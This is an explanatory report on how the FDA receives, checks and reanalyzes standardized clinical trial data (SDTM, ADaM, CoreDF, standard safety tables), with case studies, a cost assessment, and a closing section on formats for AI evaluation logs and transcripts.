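| STUDYID | TSPARMCD | TSVAL | TSVALNF |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP01 | SSTDTC | 2025-03-12 | |

SSTDTC is the code for the study start date. The program checks that BP01 matches the study's identifier in the tagging file, then reads the date. Because the date is after December 17, 2016, the program looks for the demographics dataset (dm.xpt), the subject-level analysis dataset (adsl.xpt) and the define files. If any of these files is missing, the whole submission fails.

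If the sponsor of an older trial sends any .xpt dataset, it should add a simplified ts.xpt, with only the four columns above, to show that the trial is exempt. If the date in that file is early enough, such as 2015-06-01, the program does not require SDTM or ADaM. Some newer studies are also exempt, such as pilot studies and failed studies in a generic drug application. For these, the sponsor leaves the date blank and enters "NA" in the last column.

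The FDA relies on the sponsor for the start date, so a false date could get a submission past the program, though a reviewer might notice that it didn't match the patients' consent dates. The program checks only whether a few key files are present and correctly labelled, so a trial could pass with blood pressures in the wrong units. It doesn't check the folder for analyses that combine several studies. The FDA also doesn't apply it to human trial data in commercial INDs, even though the standards are required there too.

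This automatic enforcement began almost five years after the first studies came under the rule. The FDA first published the criteria in 2016 and promised companies 30 days' notice before it used them, according to *FDA sets deadline for study data technical rejection criteria* (Mezher, 2021). It then revised them more than once. One revision introduced the simplified ts.xpt, as an FDA timeline shows. In March 2021 the FDA began warning sponsors whose submissions would have failed. In July, the FDA (2021) confirmed that rejections would start on September 15, 2021.

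The delay probably had little effect at first. A trial that began in early 2017 might not have reached the FDA until several years later, so few of the earliest applications would have included studies covered by the new requirement. The warnings also gave companies six months to find mistakes in their submissions before the FDA began rejecting submissions for them.

### What the Conformance Guide only recommends

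The Conformance Guide is much longer than the binding guidance and explains in far more detail how to prepare the data. But its pages are headed "Contains Nonbinding Recommendations", and a sponsor may use another method that satisfies the law. Confusingly, the FDA's binding guidance incorporates the Guide by reference but also describes it as nonbinding.

The difference is clearest in particular cases:

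| Sponsors must | The FDA recommends that sponsors |
|---|---|
| Send study data electronically | Split datasets larger than 5 gigabytes and send both the parts and the whole |
| Use a standard and version that the Catalog allows | Plan for SDTM before the study begins |
| Use the terminologies that the Catalog requires | Explain unusual choices in a reviewer's guide |
| Ask for a waiver to use an unsupported version | Submit a study data standardization plan early |

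In the Guide, "required" usually means that the FDA requires something under a law, a regulation or the binding guidance. It can also refer to CDISC's own label for a column, and the FDA doesn't necessarily require that column. Sponsors have to work out which meaning applies. For some documents, the FDA states its position explicitly. For example, it prefers PHUSE's template for the SDTM reviewer's guide but doesn't require it.

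Ignoring a recommendation can still cause problems. A review division may ask for something that is only a recommendation in the Guide, and some divisions have their own technical instructions, which the FDA tells sponsors to follow where they differ from the Guide. Omitting the reviewer's guide won't make a submission fail the four automatic tests, but the company's staff may have to answer the questions it would have covered while the FDA is deciding whether to approve the drug.

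## What FDA reviewers do with the files

An application that passes the automatic tests on receipt goes to a review team. Medical reviewers judge whether the drug is safe and useful, statisticians check the company's main results, and data specialists help both groups with the files. Before the analysis starts, someone has to check whether the datasets are good enough to use.

### Checking the datasets against rules

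CDISC publishes conformance rules that a program can use to check whether datasets follow CDISC standards. In the invented blood pressure trial, the program could detect a missing VSTESTCD column in the vital signs domain, or two rows for the same patient in the demographics domain.

The FDA has its own business rules, which describe what reviewers need from the data, and validator rules, which detail how the agency tests for it. Sponsors should check their datasets against CDISC's rules and the FDA's business rules before they submit, then fix each discrepancy or explain it in a reviewer's guide. They can also run the validator rules to see what the reviewer will see.

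The FDA needs its own rules because a dataset can have the right layout and still be hard to analyze. For example, a list of side effects might follow the standard but leave out the severity of some, and a reviewer counting severe side effects would miss any severe ones among them. Pinnacle 21 (2014) described an FDA project called DataFit, which added rules to check whether data were "fit for use" in a modern review.

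Both kinds of rule work best on mistakes that leave a contradiction or a gap in the files:

| Mistake in the invented trial | Would a rule catch it? |
|---|---|
| Someone enters patient 001's visit date as 04/07/2025 | Yes, the format is wrong |
| Patient 002 has a treatment group but no record of any dose | Yes, two datasets disagree |
| The investigator writes 183 on the form instead of 138 | Probably not, since 183 is a possible blood pressure |
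| The sponsor swaps the treatments of patients 002 and 005 in every dataset | No, the datasets still agree |
| The sponsor uses a different baseline from the one in its analysis plan | No, the program doesn't read the plan |

The swapped treatments would do the most damage. The drug group's mean change would be (−12 − 2) ÷ 2 = −7, and the placebo group's would be (−3 − 19 + 1) ÷ 3 = −7. The drug's apparent effect would disappear, and the datasets would still pass every rule.

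### CoreDF and JumpStart

A medical reviewer may not know what to do with a list of failed rules. The Office of Computational Science, part of the FDA's drug center, therefore runs a service called Core DataFitness, or CoreDF. An FDA poster describes it as the main source of automated data quality reports for all new applications. The poster includes a sample report on a trial with 30 patients. These are some of its findings, with the problem each could cause:

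| Finding | Possible problem |
|---|---|
| 5 randomized patients have no record of treatment | The patients never took the drug, or their dosing records are missing |
| 14 treatments took place after the recorded date of the last treatment | Either date could be wrong, so the length of treatment is uncertain |
| 6 side effects have no severity or toxicity grade | Some analyses may leave them out |
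| All 22 derived variables in the define file lack a method | A reviewer can't recalculate them |

Someone still has to interpret these findings. The five patients without treatment records were all in an "observation cohort", so perhaps nobody meant to treat them. In that case the sponsor should have left their actual treatment (ACTARM) blank. The mistake could affect a safety result. If 5 of the 25 treated patients had headaches, the true rate would be 20 percent, but a program that counted all 30 patients as treated would report 17 percent.

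Another CoreDF report compares investigators' descriptions of side effects with the dictionary terms the sponsor chose. A score of 100 means the two are identical, and 0 means the program found no adequate match. "Right Side Abdominal Pain" coded as "Abdominal pain" scores 0, although the code is reasonable, because the program compares only spelling. The score mainly helps reviewers find terms they can skip.

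CoreDF analysts also meet with the medical reviewers to go through the findings. At the time of the poster, the office was adding a report to help reviewers trace ADaM values back to SDTM.

The same office's JumpStart service gives more detailed help, but only for a limited number of applications. Its data experts run the first analyses and flag anything the review team should follow up on. According to Pink Sheet's *CDER's Automated NDA Assessment Tool May Expand Beyond Clinical Reviews* (2014), they deliver a data fitness assessment and exploratory safety analyses within two weeks of the application's arrival. The FDA has 60 days to decide whether to file an application, so if the experts find that a dataset is unusable, the agency can ask for a new one before it decides.

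### The standard safety tables

At a 2022 workshop, an FDA official said that the agency had no standard process for safety reviews and that practice varied widely between review divisions (slides in Duke-Margolis, *DM-FDA Public Workshop on Advancing Pre-market Safety Analytics*, 2022). The FDA has since developed a standard set of safety tables and figures, with 60 tables and 22 figures by Beasley's count in *Standard Safety Tables & Figures for New Drug and Biologic Applications*.

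Under FDA's *Good Review Practices* (2025), clinical data scientists in the Office of New Drugs produce the set for each application. They first agree on the approach with the medical and statistical reviewers, because some trial designs, such as those in which patients switch treatments halfway, need different tables. The medical reviewers then interpret the results. Statisticians advise on uncertainty and missing data, and can run extra analyses.

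The data scientists always produce a core set of tables and figures covering side effects, laboratory results, vital signs and differences between groups of patients. Expanded analyses go into more detail, and reviewers can request optional displays. There are also special guides for kidney injury and muscle injury.

A reviewer checking for kidney injury, for example, starts with the standard set. It shows kidney-related side effects, the average change in creatinine (a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys work badly), and how many patients exceeded certain thresholds. If those results look worrying, the reviewer can request the kidney guide, which adds the time until each problem began, the action taken with the drug, and analyses of individual patients.

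Beasley explains that the side effect tables no longer include the investigators' opinions on whether the drug caused each problem, so a reader has to compare how often the problem occurred in each group. So far, the laboratory thresholds apply only to adults. Sponsors don't have to present their own safety results in this format, because FDA staff can produce the tables from the datasets.

### One program for many companies' trials

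FDA staff can produce these tables quickly because they don't have to write a new program for each trial. This one counts the patients who had each side effect after starting treatment:

```
proc sql;
  select TRTA, AEDECOD, count(distinct USUBJID) as patients
  from adae
  where SAFFL="Y" and TRTEMFL="Y"
  group by TRTA, AEDECOD;
quit;
```

The "where" line selects rows by their SAFFL and TRTEMFL flags, and "count(distinct USUBJID)" counts each patient once per term. For the invented trial, the program would count one patient with a headache and one with dizziness, both on the drug.

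The program contains no drug, disease or company name. It would run unchanged on another company's cancer trial with 2,000 patients, because that company's ADAE dataset would use the same column names for the same things.

Standard names also let software identify a dataset's type. JMP, a maker of statistical software, explains in *Report Analyses and Calculations* that its program treats an SDTM dataset as findings if it has a column whose name ends in TESTCD, as interventions if one ends in TRT, and as events if one ends in TERM. The program ignores any dataset whose type it can't identify, so a reviewer should check that no unusual dataset has been left out of the analysis.

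Programs that analyze a trial's main result usually need more changes than safety programs do. The program for the invented trial selects AVISIT="WEEK 8", but another company might write "Week 8" or measure the outcome after a year. The FDA can therefore automate more of the safety review than of the effectiveness review.

These programs also depend on the file format. In 2025 the FDA tested Dataset-JSON, a newer CDISC format that could replace the SAS transport files. Industry volunteers submitted datasets from five clinical and three nonclinical studies in the old format, in the new format, and converted from the new format back to the old. The FDA concluded that Dataset-JSON was no better than its existing process, and that adopting it too early could make reviewers and analysts less productive.

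### Reproducing the main result

Statistical reviewers have had programming help since 2019 from a dedicated group, which became the Division of Analytics and Informatics in 2022. Sun's *Experiences of CDER Statistical Analysts with NDA/BLA reviews* describes the group's work, including checking data quality, replicating the sponsor's results and running additional analyses. The analysts usually read the two reviewer's guides before they open any data.

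For the invented trial, an analyst would apply the sponsor's row conditions to ADVS and recalculate the difference of −14.2 mmHg. If this matches the figure in the sponsor's report, the analyst has reproduced the result.

In practice, the files often make this difficult. Sun describes some define files that don't explain how the sponsor calculated a variable, and others that use numeric codes without giving their meaning. Some sponsors put all their analyses in a single program, so the analyst has to search through it for the main one. Others cite a program in a table's footnote but don't submit the program.

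Macros cause several of the problems Sun describes. A macro is a block of SAS code that other programs call by name, which saves companies from rewriting the same steps. One macro may call several others. If the sponsor leaves a macro out of the submission, any program that calls it won't run at the FDA. Even if all the macros are included, an analyst may have to open several files to find the line that selects the patients.

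### Asking the sponsor

When reviewers can't answer a question from the files, the FDA sends the sponsor an information request. Sun reproduces one about dose and side effects. The sponsor had reported the average weekly dose and the number of side effects in each dose category. The FDA asked for a step-by-step procedure for calculating both from the submitted ADaM datasets, with enough detail for its reviewers to replicate the numbers. If the sponsor had combined two datasets to make a third, it had to explain how.

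The FDA also asked for simplified SAS code to generate the tables. The code could not contain macros and could read only datasets the sponsor had submitted. A program that uses an intermediate dataset stored on the company's computers can work there but fail at the FDA, which does not have the file.

"Average weekly dose" can have more than one meaning. Suppose a patient takes 100 mg a day for two weeks, stops for two weeks because of a side effect, and then takes 100 mg a day for four more weeks. The total is 4,200 mg, which averages 525 mg a week over the full eight weeks but 700 mg a week over the six weeks on treatment. If the table divides patients at 600 mg a week, this patient's side effects could go in either category. A reviewer with only the dosing records and the finished table would have to guess which definition the sponsor used.

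Sun recommends that sponsors prevent such requests by writing comments in their code, using a separate program for each purpose, and including short code extracts in the reviewer's guides. Footnotes to the report's tables could also name the datasets, the program, the statistical model and the rules for including patients.

### Changing the assumptions

Reproducing −14.2 shows that the sponsor's arithmetic was right, but the result leaves out patient 003, who missed the week 8 visit. The reviewer can include this patient by also selecting the ADVS row that carries the week 4 reading forward.

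The drug group's mean then becomes −11.67, and the difference from placebo shrinks from −14.2 to −10.3 mmHg.

This rule makes the arithmetic easy, but it isn't recommended because it treats a guess as a real measurement, which makes the result look more certain than it is. A common alternative is multiple imputation, in which a program fills the gap many times with different plausible values and combines the results, so that the final figure reflects the uncertainty.

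Another simple assumption is that the patient got no lasting benefit and went back to the baseline pressure of 148:

| Treatment of patient 003 | Drug group's mean change | Difference from placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the patient out | −15.5 | −14.2 |
| Carry the last reading forward | −11.67 | −10.3 |
| Assume a return to baseline | −10.33 | −9.0 |

A reviewer can also ask how badly patient 003 would have had to do to change the conclusion. The two groups would have the same mean if this patient's pressure had risen by 27, from 148 to 175. The patient's reading at week 4 was 144, so a rise that large seems unlikely. Statisticians call this a tipping point analysis. In a real trial, they usually look for the point at which the result stops being statistically significant.

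Reviewers can also use the population flags to change which patients an analysis includes. To compare women with men, the reviewer adds SEX to the program's "class" line. In the invented trial, the drug's advantage over placebo is 11 mmHg in women and 17 mmHg in men. Only one woman and one man on the drug had a week 8 reading, so these results don't support any conclusion.

A reviewer can check whether one hospital is responsible for the result by repeating the analysis, leaving out a different hospital each time. If the drug's effect disappears when one hospital is left out, inspectors have a good reason to go there. Sun's division also runs analyses to help choose which sites to inspect.

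Statistical reviewers record their work in a standard template, which the FDA revised in 2012 (Gaffney, *Revised FDA Manual Provides Statistical Reviewers with Standardized Template*, 2012). The agency publishes many of the reviews after it approves a drug, so outsiders can see where its analysis differed from the company's.

### Reviews in which reanalysis mattered

The FDA's review of the anticoagulant edoxaban (Savaysa) led to a restriction on who should take it. Anticoagulants prevent blood clots. Edoxaban's maker, Daiichi Sankyo, compared it with warfarin, an older anticoagulant, in people with atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that can lead to strokes. The trial met its goal of showing that edoxaban was not worse than warfarin at preventing strokes and clots elsewhere in the body. In the FDA's *Office Director Memo*, the director wrote that there was "no question" about the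 drug's effectiveness.

The result looked different when reviewers divided the patients by creatinine clearance, a measure of how fast the kidneys filter the blood. DAIC (2015), a cardiology trade publication, gives the figures for patients at or below 95 milliliters per minute:

| Creatinine clearance | Share of patients | Edoxaban compared with warfarin |
|---|---|---|
| All patients | 100% | Not worse |
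| 95 mL/min or less | 77% | Strokes and clots about a third less frequent (hazard ratio 0.68, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 0.84) |
| More than 95 mL/min | 23% | More ischemic strokes, the kind caused by blocked arteries |

The company's overall result was correct, but it combined a large group that did better on edoxaban with a smaller group that did worse. According to FDA's *Drug Trials Snapshot*, blood levels of the drug were too low in patients with a clearance above 95 because their healthy kidneys were removing too much of it.

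A reviewer who divides patients into enough subgroups will eventually find a difference by chance, but there was other evidence for this one. The FDA's clinical pharmacologists compared the rates of major bleeding at cut points of 70, 80 and 90. The better the patients' kidney function, the lower the rate on edoxaban was relative to warfarin. An anticoagulant that causes less bleeding is probably also preventing fewer clots, so the bleeding data supported the explanation based on blood levels.

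Reviewers still disagreed about what to do. The FDA gave its outside advisers several options, including approving the drug only for patients with impaired kidneys and approving a higher dose for patients with normal kidneys. The company hadn't tested the higher dose in the main trial (Pink Sheet, *Savaysa A-Fib Data Led To Conflicting FDA Views On Dose, Population*). The FDA approved the tested dose in January 2015. The drug has three boxed warnings, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and the first is against using edoxaban for atrial fibrillation in patients with a clearance above 95 (FDA, *Labeling*).

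Reanalysis can also support the company. Daiichi Sankyo ran a separate trial of edoxaban in more than 8,000 people with blood clots in their veins. In patients with poor kidney function or low body weight, the FDA's exploratory analyses found that edoxaban worked about as well as warfarin and was safer.

In other reviews, the dispute was over missing data. Elan developed ziconotide (Prialt) for severe chronic pain. Pink Sheet's *Prialt Review Shows Swing In FDA's Statistical Preference* reports that the FDA reanalyzed the data with a more conservative rule for missing values, because it feared that the protocol's analysis could exaggerate the drug's effect. This is a particular risk in pain trials. If a patient gets some relief but stops taking the drug because of dizziness, carrying the last pain score forward counts relief that the patient may no longer have.

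The choice of rule mattered even more for Cimzia, a drug for Crohn's disease (a chronic inflammation of the bowel). According to Pharmaceutical Approvals Monthly's *Statistical Toggle*, the drug's benefit was modest, and the method of filling in missing data determined whether the trial showed that it worked.

### AI tools in the review

The FDA launched Elsa, an internal tool based on a large language model, in June 2025. At first it mainly helped staff read, write and summarize. The FDA said it could summarize side effects for safety assessments, compare drug labels and write code for databases of nonclinical data. Staff were already using it to choose high-priority inspection targets.

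Elsa 4.0, which the FDA released by mid-2026, can also analyze numbers and draw charts. The FDA began connecting it to HALO, a new platform that combines more than 40 of the agency's sources of application and submission data, so that staff can query the data without uploading files to each chat. The agency says that its experts verify the inputs, the analysis and the use of the results, and that Elsa doesn't train on companies' data. Its announcement doesn't mention using Elsa to reproduce a trial's main result.

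It is unclear how quickly the FDA will expand its use of AI. In December 2025, the agency announced plans to use AI agents in reviews before approval, but the commissioner and the chief AI officer who promoted them have since left. The acting commissioner says AI is still a top priority (Bilodeau, 2026, *The FDA was all in on AI. Will that change?*). In November 2026, an FDA web page still presented AI as part of the agency's own work. The page uses both "AI" and "super intelligence", the name an executive order now requires, during the changeover (FDA, 2026).

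The law firm Hogan Lovells suggests that Elsa and HALO could make consistent, traceable submissions more valuable. In the invented trial, for example, if a reviewer asks an AI tool for the drug group's mean change at week 8, both −15.5 and −11.67 are defensible answers, so the reviewer needs to know which rows the tool used.

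## What standardization achieved and what it cost

The FDA was reanalyzing trials before common formats existed, as the Anturane and Relenza reviews show. In February 2005, when SDTM was less than a year old and few companies used it, an FDA statistician wrote in slides for a public meeting that "without standards every review is an adventure" and that statistical reviewers had no programmers and too few staff (Wilson 2005, *An FDA Statistical Reviewer Perspective*).

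Much of the work was finding out what the files contained. In *The Review of SDTM Datasets at CDER*, Oliva describes this problem from a medical reviewer's side. Even a single application might use two names, SGOT and AST, for the same liver test, and reviewers spent a good part of the review cleaning up data. Kubick (2013) recalls in *FDA Announces Intent to Require CDISC Standards* that when the FDA began accepting SDTM in 2004, its acting commissioner said reviewers wasted "far too much valuable time" reorganizing data.

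SDTM removed some of this work but added other steps, such as attaching the treatment groups to each dataset and turning text dates into numbers. The FDA could at least script these steps once and reuse the script for every application. In another FDA presentation, *Applying the SDTM to the Janus Data Warehouse*, Stockbridge called SDTM "not optimal for reviewers" because its main purpose was to help assemble submissions and absorb new kinds of data. Wilson told the meeting that reviewers also needed analysis datasets.

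### What Booz Allen measured

The FDA later hired the consulting firm Booz Allen to find out whether data standards were helping. The FDA's *Assessment of the Impact of Electronic Submissions and Data Standards* covers 1,656 applications for new drugs or new uses received between October 2011 and September 2016, 1,525 by the drug center and 131 by the biologics center. All arrived before the formats became compulsory, so Booz Allen was comparing companies that had chosen SDTM with companies that hadn't.

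Forty-nine percent of the drug center's applications counted as containing SDTM data. An application counted if one study had a define file and three particular datasets, even if every other study used the company's own layout. The FDA didn't track ADaM data.

Booz Allen also tested whether SDTM was complete enough for a medical review. It listed the analyses that the FDA's review template calls for and looked for the data each one needed among the 44 domains of SDTM guide 3.2. Most analyses needed some of the same four domains, which cover patients' characteristics, whether they finished the trial, and what doses they took. SDTM also had the domains that the standard safety analyses needed, such as side effects, laboratory results and heart tracings.

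FDA's *CDER Study Data Standards Research and Development* explains that effectiveness data are harder to standardize across trials because they are specific to the disease. Almost every trial records side effects, but only some measure blood pressure or the size of a tumor. Six sections of the template contained analyses that varied by disease or type of drug, and five of those were about effectiveness. Reviewers often used ADaM datasets for these analyses instead.

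Even when an SDTM domain is present, its data can be poor. In focus groups, medical reviewers told Booz Allen that SDTM datasets often mixed units because sponsors had copied values straight from the case report forms. One reviewer called such datasets uninterpretable. Another said the value of standardized data depended on whether the sponsor had "cared enough to do a good job with it".

Even so, most reviewers liked having standardized data. Of the about 50 medical reviewers who answered questions about it, 90 percent agreed that it made standard analyses easier to complete, and 88 percent agreed that it reduced the time they spent preparing data. About seven in ten said it left them more time for other analyses. These are opinions, and not always well-informed ones, since about a fifth of the staff in the wider survey weren't sure whether they had ever reviewed an application with SDTM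 or ADaM data.

The review times are less encouraging. This table shows how many days the drug center's medical reviewers took on average, with the number of applications in brackets. The FDA reviews priority applications faster than standard ones, and some applications of each kind had deadlines about two months later than the rest. The table leaves out applications that companies substantially amended during review.

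| Type of application | With SDTM | Without SDTM |
|---|---|---|
| Priority, earlier deadline | 123 (15) | 140 (16) |
| Priority, later deadline | 152 (49) | 173 (13) |
| Standard, earlier deadline | 254 (119) | 237 (96) |
| Standard, later deadline | 257 (60) | 234 (8) |

With SDTM data, reviewers finished priority applications about three weeks sooner but took about three weeks longer on standard ones. Some of the groups compared are tiny. Review length is also a poor measure of the time the format saved, because reviewers work to deadlines and may spend any time they save on extra analyses. In the survey, 85 percent of medical reviewers agreed that standardized data gave them more "think time".

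Other results favored SDTM. The drug center refused to file 2 percent of original applications that had SDTM data and 9 percent of those that didn't. In the largest group, it approved 61 percent of applications with SDTM data on the first attempt, compared with 50 percent of the others. But a company organized enough to adopt an optional standard is probably better at preparing the rest of its application.

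For a smaller set of applications, Booz Allen tried a finer measure, counting how many of 48 standard analyses the FDA's software could produce from each application's main studies. The applications with high scores did not prompt fewer information requests, although fewer would be expected if better-standardized data answered reviewers' questions.

These measures support the claim that standardized data made common analyses easier, especially safety analyses, but none of them shows how often reviewers reproduced a trial's main result.

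### Pooling 372 antidepressant trials

A common format should help most when someone combines trials from many companies, because a reviewer with only one trial has just one layout to learn. Stockbridge gives two examples from before SDTM. FDA staff went through 98 new drug applications to find out whether it was safe to give patients a placebo in short trials of blood pressure drugs. Another project pooled patient-level data from 35 studies to look for a placebo effect in readings from wearable blood pressure monitors. Each project took about 10 person-years.

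The FDA's work on antidepressants was larger. In 2004 it pooled 24 trials in children and adolescents, in which about 4 percent of patients on the drugs had suicidal thoughts or behavior, compared with 2 percent on placebo. The agency's advisers asked it to check adults as well, so it requested data from eight companies with antidepressants on the market. The companies sent data from 406 trials with 103,491 participants. After the FDA removed duplicates, very small trials and others that didn't qualify, 372 trials with 99,231 participants remained, according to *Risk of suicidality in clinical trials of antidepressants in adults*, by Stone, Laughren and colleagues.

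All the companies sent SAS transport files, so the FDA could open them all. But each company stored trial records in its own way, so the agency had to design a dataset for the project and ask every company to fill it in. The columns included age, sex, treatment, depression scores, and the type and timing of each patient's most severe suicidal event.

*Overview for December 13 Meeting of Psychopharmacologic Drugs Advisory Committee (PDAC)* (Laughren, 2006) introduces the FDA reviews that document the work involved. The agency sent four versions of its request between December 2004 and August 2005 because it kept changing how it wanted the data collected and coded. The datasets then arrived over the course of a year. FDA staff checked the number of trials, the number of patients in each group and the range of values in each column, and sent the companies questions. GlaxoSmithKline submitted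 data on its depression trials of one drug, bupropion, five times.

The companies also had to find the suicidal events. They searched their records for fragments of words such as "overdos", "hang" and "gas", then removed false matches such as "epigastric pain". Trained raters classified the remaining matches without knowing which treatment each patient had received. Independent experts had done this in the children's analysis, but the FDA considered that impractical with almost 100,000 adults and left it to the companies.

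SDTM would have helped with only part of this. If all the trials had used it, the FDA could have taken age, sex, treatment and the date each patient left from the same columns every time, and would probably have had fewer mistakes to send back. Someone would still have had to choose the trials and decide whether a particular overdose was a suicide attempt.

The FDA found that, across all the trials, antidepressants had no clear effect on suicidal thoughts and behavior combined. But among people under 25 with psychiatric conditions, the odds of suicidal behavior were 2.3 times as high on an antidepressant as on placebo (95% confidence interval 1.04 to 5.09). Among those 65 or older, the odds were much lower on the drugs. Outside researchers had earlier pooled figures that companies had given to the British regulator, but they couldn't divide the patients by age without patient-level data.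 The FDA therefore needed patient-level data to make its discovery, but it didn't need a common layout. The work took almost two years from the first request to the finished reviews.

Stockbridge's presentation was about a planned database called Janus, which would hold many companies' trials in one structure and make such questions quicker to answer. More than a decade later, Booz Allen's list of FDA review tools included a version of Janus for pooling trials, but FDA reviewers still had difficulty even finding similar applications.

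### What reanalysis needs besides a format

Several other things were in place when the FDA reanalyzed these trials, the first being access to patient-level data. A company with a disappointing trial would have little reason to share this data voluntarily, but US law already required companies to submit it with drug applications decades before SDTM existed.

The FDA also had people who could use the data. The Swedish agency that assessed Relenza normally had no statistician in its primary review, and it accepted an explanation it couldn't test. But when the FDA first received SDTM files, most of its reviewers didn't fully understand the standard and had little time to learn it, a CDISC director said in FDAnews' *Sponsors Increasing Use of SDTM Standards for Trial Data*. Drug companies help fund the FDA's staff and computer systems through fees they pay under a law Congress renews every five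 years.

The FDA can hold up an application, which gives companies a reason to answer its questions. In Booz Allen's smaller set, the FDA sent information requests on 56 applications, and for 44 of them it sent the first request within the 60-day filing period. Almost half of those early requests involved missing or unusable data. If a reviewer without this power asked the same questions, the company could delay its answers or ignore the questions.

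Common tools are a smaller benefit of standardization. FDA statisticians used SAS, a general-purpose program, on companies' own layouts for years. Software built for SDTM can produce a safety table sooner, but in the Booz Allen survey, 75 percent of 114 primary reviewers said they modified the output before putting it in a review.

| Condition | Did the FDA reanalyze trials without it? | Judgment |
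|---|---|---|
| Patient-level data | No | Necessary |
| Staff able to analyze it | No | Necessary |
| Power to delay or refuse approval | No | Probably necessary when the company would rather not cooperate |
| Common tools | Yes | Lower the cost |
| Standard layout | Yes | Lowers the cost, most of all for safety analyses and pooled trials |

The last judgment could be too harsh. If learning each company's layout takes weeks, an understaffed agency may reanalyze only the trials that already look suspicious. A standard layout could then let the agency check trials routinely instead of occasionally, even though it isn't necessary for any single reanalysis.

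Companies probably would not all have adopted the same format without a legal requirement. In early 2005, FDA officials were complaining that companies had been slow to adopt SDTM (FDAnews, *FDA Urging Industry to Adopt SDTM for Submissions*, 2005). By June 2006, the agency had received only seven submissions that used it, according to the trade article *Clinical research standardization effort is saving money*. Ten years later, just over half of the applications to the agency's drug center had at least one study in SDTM.

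This evidence doesn't show how much the format itself contributed. The rule arrived within a few years of JumpStart, compulsory electronic folders and a dedicated programming group for statisticians, each of which could have made reviews easier. FDA's 2025 annual assessment has a section called "Impact of Requiring Standards", but the section doesn't measure that impact. Booz Allen didn't try a better test, which would be to give similar reviewers the same trial in a company's old layout and in SDTM and ADaM, then compare their speed and mistakes.

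### What sponsors pay

When SDTM was new, a company could rebuild its clinical database around the standard or keep its own layout and convert the data at the end. Applied Clinical Trials' *New Data Standards and Policies Aim to Spur Clinical Research* reported that large companies were likely to run pilots before choosing. A company that converted at the end could leave its existing systems alone, but it had to repeat the work for every study and risked losing the link between the data and the published result. The 2006 article on the conversion effort, which Relias Media also carried, warned that existing companies couldn't predict how long the change would take or what it would cost.

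Supporters of the standards expected large savings. Bao, Cromer and colleagues, who work for the software maker JMP, repeat an early estimate that using CDISC standards from the start of a project can save 70 to 90 percent of the time and resources spent before the first patient enrolls. Rebecca Kush, who helped produce that estimate, led CDISC at the time. The estimate applies only to companies that plan for the standards from the beginning, so it is of little use for judging the time and resources needed to convert an old trial.

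Companies also had to work out what the standard meant. The early version covered mainly the safety data common to most trials, and Contract Pharma reported that each sponsor had to decide how to arrange everything else. After the standard grew, the FDA still saw wide variation in how sponsors interpreted its requirements, according to Pink Sheet's *Data Standards*. Sponsors wanted a technical "postmortem" after each review, covering problems that had annoyed reviewers but weren't bad enough for the agency to refuse the application. Without that feedback, a company could repeat the same mistake in its next application. Booz Allen's focus groups described large differences in quality between teams at the same company.

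Late changes can be especially laborious because the files depend on one another. Cytel's *It Got Worse Than Expected* (2026) describes a vaccine submission on which the FDA's biologics center sent requests over three years. The contractor first thought it would only have to rearrange some SDTM data. One request was to put cases of the disease that the vaccine was meant to prevent in a different domain from ordinary side effects. Moving those cases changed the ADaM side effects dataset, so the team had to build a new dataset for effectiveness and regenerate the tables that used the old side effects dataset. It also had to update the define files, reviewer's guides, annotated forms and standardization plan to match.

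Some of the FDA's requests were for columns that SDTM doesn't normally allow in those domains, including calculated values such as how long an event lasted. In one study, the checking software reported 166 issues, 45 of which came from additions the FDA had requested. The team had to explain these in the reviewer's guide.

The changes also undermined reproducibility, which the formats are supposed to protect. Several studies already had finished reports, so the team had to keep one set of files that matched the original report and another that met the new requests. In some cases it updated the datasets but not the programs that produced the tables, so it could no longer reproduce the analyses from the new files. This is only one case, and Cytel has a reason to stress how hard submissions are because it sells help with them. But the same mismatch could arise in any submission where each file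 is built from the one before.

Standardization probably costs small sponsors more relative to their size. A company has to pay for training, data-checking software and staff who know the standards even if it runs only one trial, while a large company can spread the expense over dozens. Neither Booz Allen nor Cytel quantifies this. The closest evidence concerns researchers outside industry who run their own studies. Between late 2011 and 2016, they sent 90 percent of their 10,935 investigational applications on paper, and Booz Allen suggested that they might lack the resources or knowledge to submit electronically. The FDA exempted noncommercial applications from the study data rule, but a small company hoping to sell its first drug has to follow it.

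### A file format that is hard to replace

The SAS transport format dates from the 1980s, and its limits still affect how sponsors prepare data. It restricts column names to 8 characters, labels to 40, and text values to 200. If an investigator in the invented blood pressure trial described a side effect in 450 characters, the sponsor would have to put the first part in the side effects dataset and the rest in two or more rows of a supplemental dataset. A reviewer would then have to join the pieces to read the description.

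The format also wastes space. Every value in a text column takes up the same number of characters, so if one comment is 200 characters long, a comment of "none" also takes up 200. Numbers are stored in a form designed for IBM mainframes, so modern software has to convert them.

CDISC and the FDA chose the format because almost everyone in the industry already used SAS. The choice was sensible, but two decades of submissions have made the format harder to replace. Sponsors' programs write files in it, the FDA's tools read them, and CDISC designed SDTM's column names to fit it. A replacement has to be good enough to justify changing all of that.

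Dataset-JSON is the main candidate. It uses JSON, a text format that programs commonly use to exchange data, and has none of these limits on names and text. The FDA joined a PHUSE project to evaluate it in 2023. According to the FDA, the 2025 test on five clinical and three nonclinical studies was meant to confirm that the agency could receive the files and that converting them left the data unchanged. The agency did not find the format superior to its existing process.

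That is a good reason not to switch yet, but the test couldn't show much about the new format's advantages. The datasets were originally transport files, so the sponsors had already shortened the names and split the long text. Converting the files to Dataset-JSON wouldn't undo that. A fairer comparison would start with data prepared for the new format and give reviewers tools designed to read it. The FDA plans to take part in more tests but hasn't set dates.

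China and Japan also require SAS transport files, according to Bao and colleagues. If the FDA switched to another format, companies applying in those countries would still have to produce SAS transport files until the regulators there switched too.

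## Which AI evaluation records already have a common format

AI testers have no required format like the FDA's, but several research groups have built formats for test results. An AI evaluation gives a model a set of tasks and scores its answers. Software called the harness presents the tasks, gives the model tools such as a web browser, and records what happens. The scorer, which can be a program, another model or a person, decides whether each answer passes.

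The harness stores the run in an evaluation log. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) divides the log into inputs (the instructions and tools the model starts with), execution (everything the model does, step by step) and outputs (the model's final answer and the scorer's decision).

The step-by-step part of an evaluation record is called the transcript. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, says a transcript contains the task instruction, the model's commentary and reasoning, its tool calls, and what the tools return. Transcripts matter most for agents, AI systems that work through a task in many steps. According to the survey *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), agent logs need to cover tool use and messages between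 agents, which ordinary software logs don't.

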